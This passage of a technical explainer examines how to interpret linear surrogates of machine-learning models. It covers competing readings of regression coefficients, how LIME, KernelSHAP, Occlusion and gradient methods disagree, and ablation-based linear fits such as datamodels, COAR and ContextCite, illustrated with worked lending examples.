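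Buja and colleagues illustrate the wording with a regression of homelessness on the features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The coefficient for vacant property is 4.6. They would say that, after adjustment, the difference in homelessness between two tracts averages between 4 and 5 people per percentage point of difference in vacancy. The conventional wording describes pairs of tracts that differ in vacancy but match on every other feature, and such pairs may not exist. Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, also argues that the conventional wording misdescribes how regression works. He recommends the added-variable plot, which shows the adjusted output against the adjusted input. The slope of the line through that plot is the coefficient.

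The pairwise interpretation is valid for any model and any distribution with finite variances, including yes/no inputs and models whose output jumps. But it describes differences between cases, which may have several causes. Linear adjustment removes only the part of an input that a weighted sum of the others can predict. Averaging also hides differences among the pairwise slopes. For x² on [−1, 1], the slopes run from −2 to 2 and average 0, so it is true that there is no association on average, but this gives almost no information about how the output depends on x.

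Buja and colleagues' objection to imaginary pairs is also weaker for models than for census tracts. An analyst can copy a loan application, change one field and run the lender's model on both versions, but can't create a second Los Angeles with one more percent of vacant property.

### An average of derivatives

Economists usually prefer to interpret the coefficient as an average of the function's derivative, its steepness at each point. For a single continuous input, Yitzhaki proved in 1996 that

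b = ∫ f′(t) w(t) dt, with w(t) = E[x − μ | x > t] P(x > t) / Var(x),

where μ is the mean of x. The weights are never negative and sum to one. They are largest at the mean and fall to zero at the ends of the range. For a uniform input on [0, 1] they are w(t) = 6t(1 − t), which puts 69% of the weight on the middle half of the interval. The derivative of x² is 2t, and its weighted average is 1, as it should be.

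This is consistent with the pairwise formula, even though that formula gives more weight to pairs of points that are far apart. The slope between two distant points is the average derivative over the interval between them, and the middle of the range lies between more pairs than the edges do.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, extends the theorem to several inputs. Let μⱼ be the mean of input xⱼ given the values of all the other inputs, and let Δ be the gap between μⱼ and its own best linear approximation in those inputs. Then for a noise-free model,

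bⱼ = [Cov(f, xⱼ − μⱼ) + Cov(f, Δ)] / [Var(xⱼ − μⱼ) + Var(Δ)].

If μⱼ is a weighted sum of the other inputs plus a constant, Δ is zero. The coefficient is then a weighted average of the derivative with respect to xⱼ while the other inputs stay fixed, which is close to what people hope a coefficient means. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one, and they are larger for combinations of the other inputs at which xⱼ varies more. If raising xⱼ never lowers the output, the coefficient can't be negative.

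The condition applies only to the inputs, so f can have any amount of curvature. Inputs that are independent or jointly normal satisfy it, but many real inputs don't. In Kunievsky's example, average income grows roughly exponentially with years of schooling, so a regression that uses both as inputs is likely to break the condition.

When Δ isn't zero, the Var(Δ) in the denominator shrinks the genuine effect of xⱼ towards zero, and Cov(f, Δ) adds a bias. These two errors are guaranteed to cancel only if the function is linear.

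Kunievsky simulated both problems with one control variable, uniform between 0 and 5, and a million draws per run. In one setting, the variable of interest equals the sine of the control on average and has no effect on the outcome. Its coefficient was −0.512 and barely varied over 300 runs, so more data would not remove the error. In another setting, the variable equals the exponential of the control on average and has a true effect of 1. Its coefficient was 1.997, of which only 0.003 came from the true effect.

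He suggests adding an estimate of μⱼ to the regression as an extra input, which restores the weighted-average interpretation for xⱼ. But he admits that an analyst who can estimate μⱼ flexibly might reasonably ask why they are still using a linear regression.

The theorem also requires f to have a derivative. Many neural networks meet this condition, but decision trees don't, because their output is flat except at sudden jumps. The derivative of an XGBoost model is zero almost everywhere, but the coefficients of its surrogate generally aren't zero. The pairwise interpretation is safer for such models.

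Kunievsky prefers derivatives because a line can fit a function's values closely even when its slope is far from the function's. For example, the best linear approximation to x + 0.1 sin(100x) on [0, 1] has a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.94, but the function's own slope ranges from −9 to 11. The fitted slope is a correct average of those slopes but a poor guide to what a small change in x would do.

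### The line as a secant

Panjwani, a philosopher of science, wants regression coefficients to refer to something real. In *A Note on the Semantics of Linear Regression* (2024), he objects that averages don't pick out any particular rate of change in the thing being studied. His proposal rests on what he calls the "broken clock theorem". A regression line with one input crosses the true curve at least twice, much as a stopped clock is right twice a day. A line through two points of a curve is a *secant*, so the regression slope is exactly the curve's rate of change between those two points.

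His proof rotates the line slightly to show that a line with a single crossing could be improved. It requires f to be twice differentiable and makes an exception for a rare kind of flat crossing. The normal equations give a shorter proof that needs only a continuous f:

1. The error f − g averages zero, so it can't be positive everywhere or negative everywhere. The line must therefore cross the curve at least once.
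2. Suppose there were only one crossing. The error would be negative on one side and positive on the other, which would make it correlated with x. The normal equations rule that out.

For x² on [0, 1], the regression line crosses the curve at about 0.21 and 0.79. The average slope of x² between those points is their sum, 1. Many other linear approximations have no second crossing. Panjwani's example is the classical formula for momentum, mass times velocity, which agrees with the relativistic formula only at a velocity of zero.

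The secant interpretation is appealing because it is exact and specific. Its main weakness, as Panjwani concedes, is that the theorem proves that the two points exist but doesn't locate them. This weakness largely disappears for a surrogate, because an analyst can query the model, look for inputs where it agrees with the surrogate, and report them. But these may be inputs that no one could have. For example, if the lender's model is extended to a smooth curve, 2 + x², the surrogate crosses it at 0.59 and 3.41 missed payments.

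The interpretation is much weaker when there are several inputs. The surrogate is then a flat surface that cuts through the model's surface. Between two points where the surfaces meet, the change in output equals the sum of the changes in the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. This doesn't establish that any single term is the contribution of its input. Panjwani presents the extension to several inputs as straightforward, and says only that the sizes of coefficients can't be compared without knowing the points. The example of correlated inputs below suggests that the problem is more serious.

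Brannath and Scharpenberg propose a fourth interpretation, about populations instead of curves. Suppose the mix of applicants shifts so that those with more missed payments become more common, in proportion to how far they are above the mean. The slope is the resulting change in the average output divided by the change in the average input. If the shares of applicants with 0 to 4 missed payments go from 20% each to 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%, the mean number of missed payments rises from 2 to 2.2 and the mean output from 8 to 8.8, so the slope is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This interpretation is useful to a lender who expects a different mix of customers, but it holds only for shifts of this form and doesn't describe what happens to any individual applicant.

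### A weight on an input the model never reads

Suppose x₁ is standard normal and the model is f = x₁². A second input, x₂, equals x₁² plus independent noise with variance 2. The model does not use x₂.

A standard normal variable has E[x₁³] = 0, so x₁ is uncorrelated with x₁², and hence with both f and x₂. The variance of x₁² is 2. That gives:

- Cov(x₁, f) = 0 and Cov(x₁, x₂) = 0
- Cov(x₂, f) = Var(x₁²) = 2
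- Var(x₂) = 2 + 2 = 4.

Since the inputs are uncorrelated, each input's weight is its covariance with f divided by its variance. This gives x₁ a weight of 0 and x₂ a weight of 2/4 = 0.5. The constant and R² are both 0.5. The surrogate therefore predicts from x₂ alone, although the model uses only x₁.

Curvature causes this here with two dependent inputs, and missing interactions can cause it with three. An analyst running the usual check for correlated inputs would find nothing either, because the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is exactly zero.

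Better fidelity would not help. If the noise in x₂ has variance s instead of 2, the weight on x₂ and R² are both 2/(2 + s). As s falls, the surrogate fits better but puts more weight on the wrong input. At s = 0, it fits perfectly and gives x₂ a weight of 1.

Kunievsky's formula splits the coefficient on x₂ into a genuine effect and a bias. The mean of x₂ given x₁ is x₁², whose best linear approximation is the constant 1, so Δ = x₁² − 1. The genuine effect is Cov(f, x₂ − x₁²)/4 = 0, because the noise in x₂ is unrelated to f. The bias is Cov(f, Δ)/4 = 2/4 = 0.5, which is the whole coefficient. For x₁ the condition holds, because its mean is 0 whatever the value of x₂. Its weight of 0 is therefore a correct average of the derivative 2x₁, whose positive and negative values cancel.

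The other interpretations are less helpful here. Cases with a higher x₂ do have higher outputs, by a weighted average of 0.5 per unit, but that is a fact about which cases exist. The secant interpretation is the least helpful. The model and the surrogate agree at (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) and at (2, 7), and between these points the output rises by 3. The surrogate attributes all of this to the rise of x₂ from 1 to 7, but the change in x₁ caused all of it. If x₂ were a person's postcode score and x₁ their debt, an auditor could accuse the lender of using postcodes because of this coefficient.

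The coefficient is correct for predicting the model's output when only x₂ is known, but it doesn't describe how the output would change if x₂ changed.

### When the analyst can choose the inputs

An analyst who can query a model can choose its inputs, which researchers who study people usually can't do. The analyst can draw x₁ and x₂ independently, for example by shuffling the x₂ column, and run the model on the new rows. This removes all the dependence between the inputs, so Δ is zero for each of them. If the model is differentiable, each coefficient of the best linear approximation is then a weighted average of derivatives.

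In the example above, shuffling reduces the weight of x₂ to 0, the correct value. The weight of x₁ stays at 0 and R² drops from 0.5 to 0, so the surrogate doesn't capture the effect of x₁. If the analyst instead draws x₁ uniformly from [0, 1], still independently of x₂, the weights are 1 and 0 and R² is 0.94. Making the inputs independent removes the false credit to x₂, but the slope for x₁ still depends on the range the analyst picked.

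Engineers have long seen the fitted line change with the input signal, because they choose the signals they use to test a machine. In *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016) fit a line through the origin to the arctangent, a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A normally distributed signal is near zero most of the time, so the fitted line follows the steep part. A sine wave is near its extremes most of the time, so the line is flatter. A uniform signal gives a slope in between.

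They advise engineers to test with signals that resemble the ones the system will later receive. In another experiment, they fitted a linear model to an electronic circuit that imitates a stiffening spring. The model did reasonably well on signals as strong as those used in the fit, but its errors became very large on stronger signals.

That advice conflicts with using independent inputs, because the inputs a model receives in practice usually depend on one another. As with partial dependence plots, some of the shuffled rows may describe people who can't exist, and the coefficients then partly reflect how the model treats those people. Realistic rows are better for predicting the model's outputs for the next thousand applicants, while shuffled rows are better for finding out which inputs the model responds to, as long as the analyst checks that impossible cases aren't driving the result.

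The analyst can also choose inputs so that a coefficient answers one narrow question. If the lender's model receives only applications with three or four missed payments, the slope is exactly 7, the real effect of the fourth missed payment. With two values there is no room for curvature, so "one more unit" means what it appears to mean. (Local surrogates take a middle course.)

Berk and colleagues note that in a randomised experiment, the coefficient of a yes/no treatment equals the average effect of the treatment even if the rest of the regression is badly wrong. The same holds for a model with many inputs that can each be switched on or off. If an analyst sets every input by an independent coin flip, each coefficient equals the average change in output from switching that input on.

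A coefficient is still an input's average effect over the settings of the other inputs, and the analyst chooses how often each of those is on. Suppose a bank flags a payment if it has at least one of two warning signs. Adding the first sign changes the output from 0 to 1 if the second is absent, and changes nothing otherwise. If the second sign is present with probability p, independently of the first, the first sign's coefficient is 1 − p. That coefficient is 0.99 if the second sign appears in 1% of the test payments and 0.1 if it appears in 90%.

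## Why do local linear surrogates of one prediction disagree?

Two people can fit linear surrogates to the same prediction of the same model and get different coefficients without either making a mistake. Usually they altered the input in different ways or weighted the altered copies differently, so their coefficients describe different things. Most of these choices are software defaults, and many users don't know they were made.

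### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text, such as a restaurant review:

1. **Perturb.** Pick at random how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and delete every occurrence of them. Do this 5,000 times.
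2. **Query.** Run the model on each copy and record its output, for example the probability that the review is positive.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Give copies that have lost few words more weight.
4. **Fit.** Regress the outputs on yes/no variables that mark which words are present, using the weights from step 3.

A copy that has lost a share t of the distinct words gets the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

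where ν is the *kernel width*, 0.25 by default. A copy without a tenth of the words gets a weight of 0.98, a copy without half of them 0.50, and a copy without nine tenths 0.02.

LIME fits a ridge regression, but the penalty is too small to matter with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. Users often want a sparse surrogate, in which most weights are zero, so LIME can select a handful of words and fit only those. Otherwise it fits all the words and shows the largest weights.

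*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes a similar procedure for images. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour and gives each patch a 50% chance of being replaced with its average colour. It then usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive weights.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the extra step LIME takes for tables of numbers. By default, LIME splits each column into four bins with equal numbers of rows. To make a copy of the original case, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value inside it. The regression uses only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original. The weight on income is therefore a comparison between incomes in the applicant's own bin and incomes in the other three, not a slope.

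LIME generates altered copies of a case at random, so two runs on the same case give slightly different weights. Using more copies fixes this, but it doesn't remove the other causes of disagreement.

### KernelSHAP

LIME's weighting by closeness is a rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived a weighting from three conditions for the surrogate. The surrogate's constant and input weights should add up to the model's output for the case. An absent input should get zero weight. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's weight should not fall. They used results from game theory to show that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

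An input's *Shapley value* is the average change in the output when the input is added, over all orders in which someone could add the inputs one at a time. With M inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group.

Computing this directly takes a separate calculation for each input. KernelSHAP gets all the values from one weighted regression, like LIME's, in which a copy that keeps s of the M inputs has the weight

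π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)].

C(M, s) is the number of groups of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the empty input and the complete input. In practice, the software builds these two conditions into the equations instead of using an infinite weight. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets 0.0014. LIME would give the copy with one input very little weight because it is far from the original.

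Lundberg and Lee's intuition for why a regression returns an average over orders is that a Shapley value is a difference between means, and least squares estimates means. The formula can be rearranged so that the Shapley value of i is the plain average of M differences, one for each s from 0 to M − 1. Each difference is the average output of the groups of size s + 1 that contain i, minus the average output of the groups of size s that don't. Every group size therefore counts equally.

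In an unweighted regression over all groups, the middle sizes count for more because there are more groups of those sizes and because the inputs vary more between present and absent within them. A regression uses this variation to estimate its coefficients. For groups containing s of the M inputs, the number of groups is C(M, s) and the variation is proportional to s(M − s). Dividing each group's weight by both makes every size count equally in the regression too.

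Lundberg and Lee also define a missing input differently. Most models can't run with an input missing, so KernelSHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing inputs might take. In practice, it usually fills them in from other rows of the data, as a partial dependence plot does, and this carries the same risk of creating impossible cases.

### Three weights for one document

Suppose a lender approves an application (output 1) if it contains proof of identity, income and address, and otherwise rejects it (output 0). An applicant has sent all three. How much weight should the proof of income get?

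- **Remove one document at a time.** Without the proof of income, the output drops from 1 to 0, so its weight is 1. Researchers call this method *Occlusion*.
- **Shapley values.** There are six orders in which to add the documents. The output rises only when the last one arrives, and the proof of income is last in two of the six, so its weight is 2/6 = 1/3.
- **Least squares over all subsets.** There are eight possible sets of documents. The four without proof of income all have an output of 0. Of the four with it, one has an output of 1. With all eight sets counted equally, the weight is the difference between these two averages, 1/4 − 0 = 1/4.

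The other two documents get the same weights, by symmetry. Each number is a correct answer to a different question:

| Weight | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | If this applicant had left out the proof of income, how much would the output have fallen? |
| 1/3 | If the documents arrive in random order, how much does the proof of income raise the output on average? |
| 1/4 | If coin flips decide which other documents are in the file, how much does adding the proof of income raise the output on average? |

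One formula gives all three weights. The proof of income makes a difference only when both other documents are present. If each of them is independently present with probability q, the expected difference is q². Occlusion leaves both in place, so q is 1 and the weight is 1. When a coin flip decides whether each document is present, q is 1/2 and the weight is 1/4. For Shapley values, suppose each document arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If the proof of income arrives at time q, each of the others is already there with probability q, so the weight is the average of q² between 0 and 1, which is 1/3.

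LIME can give any number between 1/4 and 1, depending on the kernel width. If it drops each document by coin flip, as it does with patches of an image, and uses the closeness formula above without a ridge penalty, the weights are:

| Kernel width ν | 0.1 | 0.25 (default) | 0.5 | 1 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each document | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

When its kernel is narrow, LIME gives almost all the weight to the complete application and the versions missing one document, so it agrees with Occlusion. A very wide kernel weights every subset equally, which makes LIME the same as ordinary least squares.

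The gap between the methods grows with the number of parts. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that fires only when every pixel in a certain shape is lit. If the shape spans p patches of the image, LIME with a wide kernel gives each of them a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With ten patches, each has a LIME weight of about 0.002, a Shapley value of 0.1 and an Occlusion weight of 1. Each extra patch halves the LIME weight, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape, so the way the software divides the image affects how important each patch looks.

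The Shapley values add up to the output, 1, while the Occlusion weights add up to 3 and the least-squares weights to 3/4. Dividing the credit for the approval among the documents requires weights that add up to the output. An applicant who wonders whether they could have left one out doesn't need such weights, and a weight of 1/3 would badly mislead them.

But Occlusion can give zero weight to inputs that matter. Suppose the lender instead accepts any one of the three documents. Removing a single document from the complete application now changes nothing, so every Occlusion weight is 0, although an application with no documents would fail. The Shapley values are still 1/3, because the first document to arrive now decides the outcome, and the least-squares weights are still 1/4. Both of these methods therefore give the same weights whether the lender requires all three documents or only one.

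If the effects of the documents simply added up, with no interactions, all these methods would agree. When they disagree although they use the same definition of "removed" and enough copies, the parts must interact. (How well each set of weights predicts the output after several removals is a separate matter.)

### Eight methods, one kind of fit

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this comparison to methods that don't look like regressions. In their framework, an analyst chooses a class of simple functions, a neighbourhood of the case x₀, and a loss that measures how far a simple function g is from the model f. The explanation is the g with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. They show that eight popular methods fit this description with a linear g and differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

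Some of the eight methods use the model's *gradient*, the list of its derivatives with respect to each input. Their loss is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, which are the same everywhere, so the best-fitting weights are the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood.

| Method | Altered copies of the case | What the fit matches |
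|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | Add normal noise, shrinking to zero | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Add normal noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Add normal noise | Output |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient × Input | Multiply the whole input by a number just below 1 | Gradient |
| LIME | Keep or remove parts; fuller copies count more | Output |
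| KernelSHAP | Keep or remove parts; Shapley weighting | Output |
| Occlusion | Remove one part at a time | Drop in output |

SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same weights on average, because with normal noise the least-squares slope equals the average derivative.

The methods can disagree even when a model has only one input, so no interaction is possible. One example is the earlier lender's model, extended to the smooth curve 2 + x², which gives an applicant with four missed payments an estimated 18% risk of default.

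- Vanilla Gradients gives 8, the steepness of the curve at x = 4. SmoothGrad and C-LIME also give 8, for any amount of noise.
- Integrated Gradients gives 16. The average steepness between 0 and 4 is 4, and the method multiplies it by the input, 4.
- Occlusion gives 18 − 2 = 16 if removing the missed payments means setting them to 0. LIME and KernelSHAP agree if they use the same definition.
- KernelSHAP gives 18 − 8 = 10 if it fills in the number of missed payments from the five applicants in the lender's table, whose average output is 8.
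- Gradient × Input gives 8 × 4 = 32.

The applicant's risk is rising at a rate of 8 points per missed payment. It differs by 16 points from the risk of someone who has missed no payments, and by 10 points from that of the average applicant. The missed payments would have added 32 points if the curve had been as steep all along as it is at four missed payments, but probably no one needs that figure.

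Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by testing whether the surrogate recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. For f = 4x and an applicant with four missed payments, the methods that add noise return 4 and pass, while the others return 4 × 4 = 16 and fail. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the noise methods for continuous inputs and the keep-or-remove methods for yes/no inputs. This is good advice for people who want rates of change, but the test fails methods that return 16, which is the right answer for people who want to know how much the missed payments added in total.

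The framework is also looser than "one kind of fit" suggests. Occlusion belongs only because its loss compares the surrogate g with the drop in output instead of the output itself. Han and colleagues require the surrogate to take the same inputs as the model, so they concede that LIME isn't truly approximating the function when it uses yes/no variables to explain a model of continuous inputs. Still, the framework is useful because an analyst who uses it has to specify the neighbourhood.

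One of their experiments shows why that matters for benchmarks. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, used each method to rank the features for 100 cases, then altered the features ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Researchers who compare explanation methods can therefore determine which one does best, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how to alter the inputs.

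### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no single surrogate fits well on every neighbourhood. Each simple function g has a largest loss over all possible inputs. Let d be the smallest of these largest losses across the class of simple functions, so d measures how far f is from being simple. If an explanation g* fits f to within some small error ε on a neighbourhood of x₀, then there is another neighbourhood on which the largest loss of g* is at least d.

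The proof is short:

1. Find the input at which g* has its largest loss, and call it the adversarial input.
2. Define a new neighbourhood by drawing points uniformly from the straight line between x₀ and the adversarial input.
3. The new neighbourhood reaches the adversarial input, so the largest loss of g* on it equals its largest loss anywhere. That can't be below d, because no function in the class has a largest loss below d.

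For example, let f = x² on [0, 1], let x₀ = 0.5, and let the loss be the absolute error. The tangent at 0.5 is x − 0.25, which is nearly exact close to 0.5 but off by 0.25 at 0 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error is x − 0.125, which is off by at most 0.125, so d = 0.125. On the neighbourhood [0.5, 1], the tangent's largest error is 0.25, which is above d, as the theorem implies.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. One method may still beat another on every neighbourhood that any user cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that all explanation methods are equally good or that the choice between them is a matter of taste. The second neighbourhood in the proof can extend to any input, including applicants who could not exist. The bound applies to the largest loss on that neighbourhood, which may occur at a single point while the average loss is tiny. If the model is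 linear, d is 0 and the theorem gives no information.

The proof also never uses the assumption that g* fits well on the first neighbourhood. It works for any linear function, including one picked at random, so the theorem does not identify a cost of fitting well locally. (Separate impossibility theorems about attribution make stronger claims.)

Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. They are right, but the example of the lender with three documents is enough to show this. Their more useful conclusion is that once someone has fixed the neighbourhood and the loss, the best explanation is the one that fits best. People who disagree about weights can then work out which changes to the input they want to know about, instead of arguing about methods.

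### Settings that make an input vanish

Even when people all use LIME, they can get conflicting answers, because its settings change the neighbourhood. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what LIME's weights converge to in the easiest case, a linear model of tabular data. They used a slightly simplified version of LIME that draws the copies from a normal distribution and measures closeness by ordinary distance.

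Each LIME weight is proportional to the model's gradient for that input, so an input that the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs from input to input. For a model of ten inputs that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two inputs matter equally. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the weight on x₂ disappear.

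Their formula explains this. The weight on an input equals its coefficient in the model times the gap between two averages, the input's average value inside the case's bin and its average value outside, with closer copies counting more. The gap can be zero. This happens when the kernel width satisfies

ν² = σ² (x − m) / (m − μ)

where x is the input's value for the case, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampling distribution. The right-hand side has to be positive, so the case must lie further from the mean than the midpoint of its bin does. For a standard normal input, the bin just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.67, with its midpoint at 0.34. If the case has a value of 0.45, a kernel width of 0.58 gives the input a weight of zero, however large its coefficient in the model.

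In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME's default implementation, leaving out only its negligible ridge penalty. When the model is linear, each surrogate weight is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average value in the case's bin and its average across the other bins. Changing the number of bins can therefore make a weight zero, but changing the kernel width cannot.

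Let f(x) = x, with x spread evenly from −10 to 10. Four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A case at 0.1 is in the third bin, so its weight is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.33. A case at −0.1 is in the second bin and gets −3.33. LIME therefore gives the input opposite signs for two cases that are almost identical and have almost identical predictions. With five bins, both cases fall in the middle one. Its average is 0, as is the average of the other four, so the weight is 0 for both cases. Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same effect in a simulation with ten inputs, where going from four bins to five reduced every weight to zero.

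These weights are all calculated correctly. Values in the middle bin produce the same average output as values elsewhere. But a user who sees a weight of zero will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores the input.

Apart from sampling noise, cases in the same bins get the same explanation, and the explanation can change abruptly when a value crosses the edge of a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this may account for the instability other researchers had observed in LIME.

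For models that aren't linear, the kernel width also matters in the default software, and changing it can reverse a weight's sign. For a model trained on wine data, the weight on one chemical measurement changed sign as the width grew. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same with text, where the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

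For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg advise a large width, to avoid the range where the surrogate's coefficients shrink or change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. But a large width makes the surrogate less local. The default sets ν² to 0.75 times the number of columns, and a copy's weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of columns in which it falls outside the case's bin. A copy that differs from the case in every column therefore still gets a weight of exp(−2/3) = 0.51, about half the weight of a copy that differs in none. With the default settings, the coefficients that explain one applicant's prediction depend heavily on people nothing like that applicant.

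### How far two methods agree on images

Garreau and Mardaoui measured how much LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree on real image classifiers. They summed the Integrated Gradients over each of LIME's patches and compared each method's five highest-ranked patches. The two methods give identical weights when a model is linear in the pixels, so apart from sampling noise, the gap between them comes from curvature and interactions.

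The overlap between the two methods' lists is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. For small images, it was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with twelve layers. For larger photographs and three standard networks with 88 to 159 layers, it was between 0.35 and 0.43. Two lists of five that share three patches would score 3/7, or 0.43, and random lists would score about 0.05. So on a realistic network, the two methods typically agree on two or three of the five most important parts of a picture. The patches they disagree about are often close together, so the disagreement matters mainly to someone who wants to know which part of a lion the network relies on, not just whether it relies on the lion or the grass.

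## Why does a linear fit often predict what happens when parts are removed?

LIME deletes words or patches from one input and regresses the model's output on which of them remain. The same regression works for anything an experimenter can remove. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at MIT applied it to training images, components inside a network, and sentences in a prompt. The surrogate's prediction is always a constant plus the sum of the weights of the parts that remain.

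The linear fit predicted much of what happened when parts were removed, although there was little reason to expect this because the parts of a neural network interact so much. It worked partly because of how networks behave and partly because of how the researchers chose the ablations, the output and the score.

### Removing training images

A *datamodel* predicts how a network would have classified one particular image if someone had trained it on a different subset of the data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, built them for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, and for a set of satellite images. For CIFAR-10 they did the following:

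1. Draw a random half of the training photographs.
2. Train a new network on that half and record its output for every test photograph.
3. Repeat this 300,000 times.
4. For each test photograph, regress the recorded outputs on 50,000 yes/no variables, one per training photograph.

Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors trained 40,000 networks a day. The researchers also tried subsets of other sizes, which brought the total to almost four million networks.

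On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true outputs. The fit is worse for any single network, because training is random and two networks trained on the same photographs give slightly different outputs. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks per half to remove this noise. They also pooled all the test photographs. Some photographs are easy whichever half the network sees, so even a surrogate with only a constant for each photograph would probably correlate well with the pooled outputs. However, the relationship was still linear for the three photographs they plotted separately.

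Their test on deliberately chosen removals is more impressive. They removed between 10 and 1,280 training photographs, such as those most similar to the test photograph or those with the largest weights, then retrained. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images, again pooled. The CIFAR-10 datamodels were fitted using random halves of the data, yet they also worked for nearly complete training sets.

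Linear weights also make it easy to search for fragile predictions. To find a small set of training photographs whose removal would make the network misclassify a test photograph, an analyst picks those with the largest weights, then retrains the network without them to check. For about half of 300 test photographs, removing 250 or fewer training photographs (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough. For a fifth of the 300, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative method's estimate was more than 600.

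### Removing parts of a network

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed parts of a trained network rather than training data. Their method, COAR, sets the weights of a random group of components to zero, records the output for one image, and repeats. It then uses least squares to give each component a coefficient for that image.

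| Network | Components | Share zeroed each time | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

(A filter is a small grid of weights that detects a pattern anywhere in an image, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.)

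On new ablations of the same size, the predictions had an average correlation with the true outputs of 0.74 for the ResNet-18 and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. Shah and colleagues computed the correlation for each image separately before averaging, which is a harder test than pooling all the images. Zeroing one filter at a time and adding up the effects, as Occlusion does with inputs, gave a correlation of only 0.34 on the ResNet-50. When they zeroed 15% of the ResNet-18's filters instead of 10%, the linear fit's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

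A correlation of 0.65 means an R² of at most about 0.42, even with the best choice of scale and constant. More than half of the variation therefore remained unexplained, but the weights were still good enough to find influential filters. Shah and colleagues zeroed eight of the 22,720 filters, which cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

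They also warn that zeroing a component does more than remove it, because the later layers then receive unusual values. The surrogate predicts the effect of zeroing specifically.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

When a language model answers a question about several documents, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which sentences led to the answer. It deletes each sentence with probability one half and computes the probability that the model would still produce its original answer. It repeats this for several random deletions, then regresses the logit of that probability on which sentences remain.

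In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate with 32 ablations, about a third as many as deleting each sentence separately would take. Two sentences had most of the influence. The outputs fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and deleting both lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone.

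The method finds sentences that changed the answer, including ones the model misread, so they don't necessarily support the answer the way people usually expect a citation to.

### The linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate weights in two ways. They delete the sentences with the highest weights and measure how far the log-probability of the answer drops, and they compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues had introduced for training data:

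1. Draw some random ablations and record the model's output for each.
2. For each ablation, add up the weights of the parts that remain.
3. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the sums and the outputs, which compares only their order.

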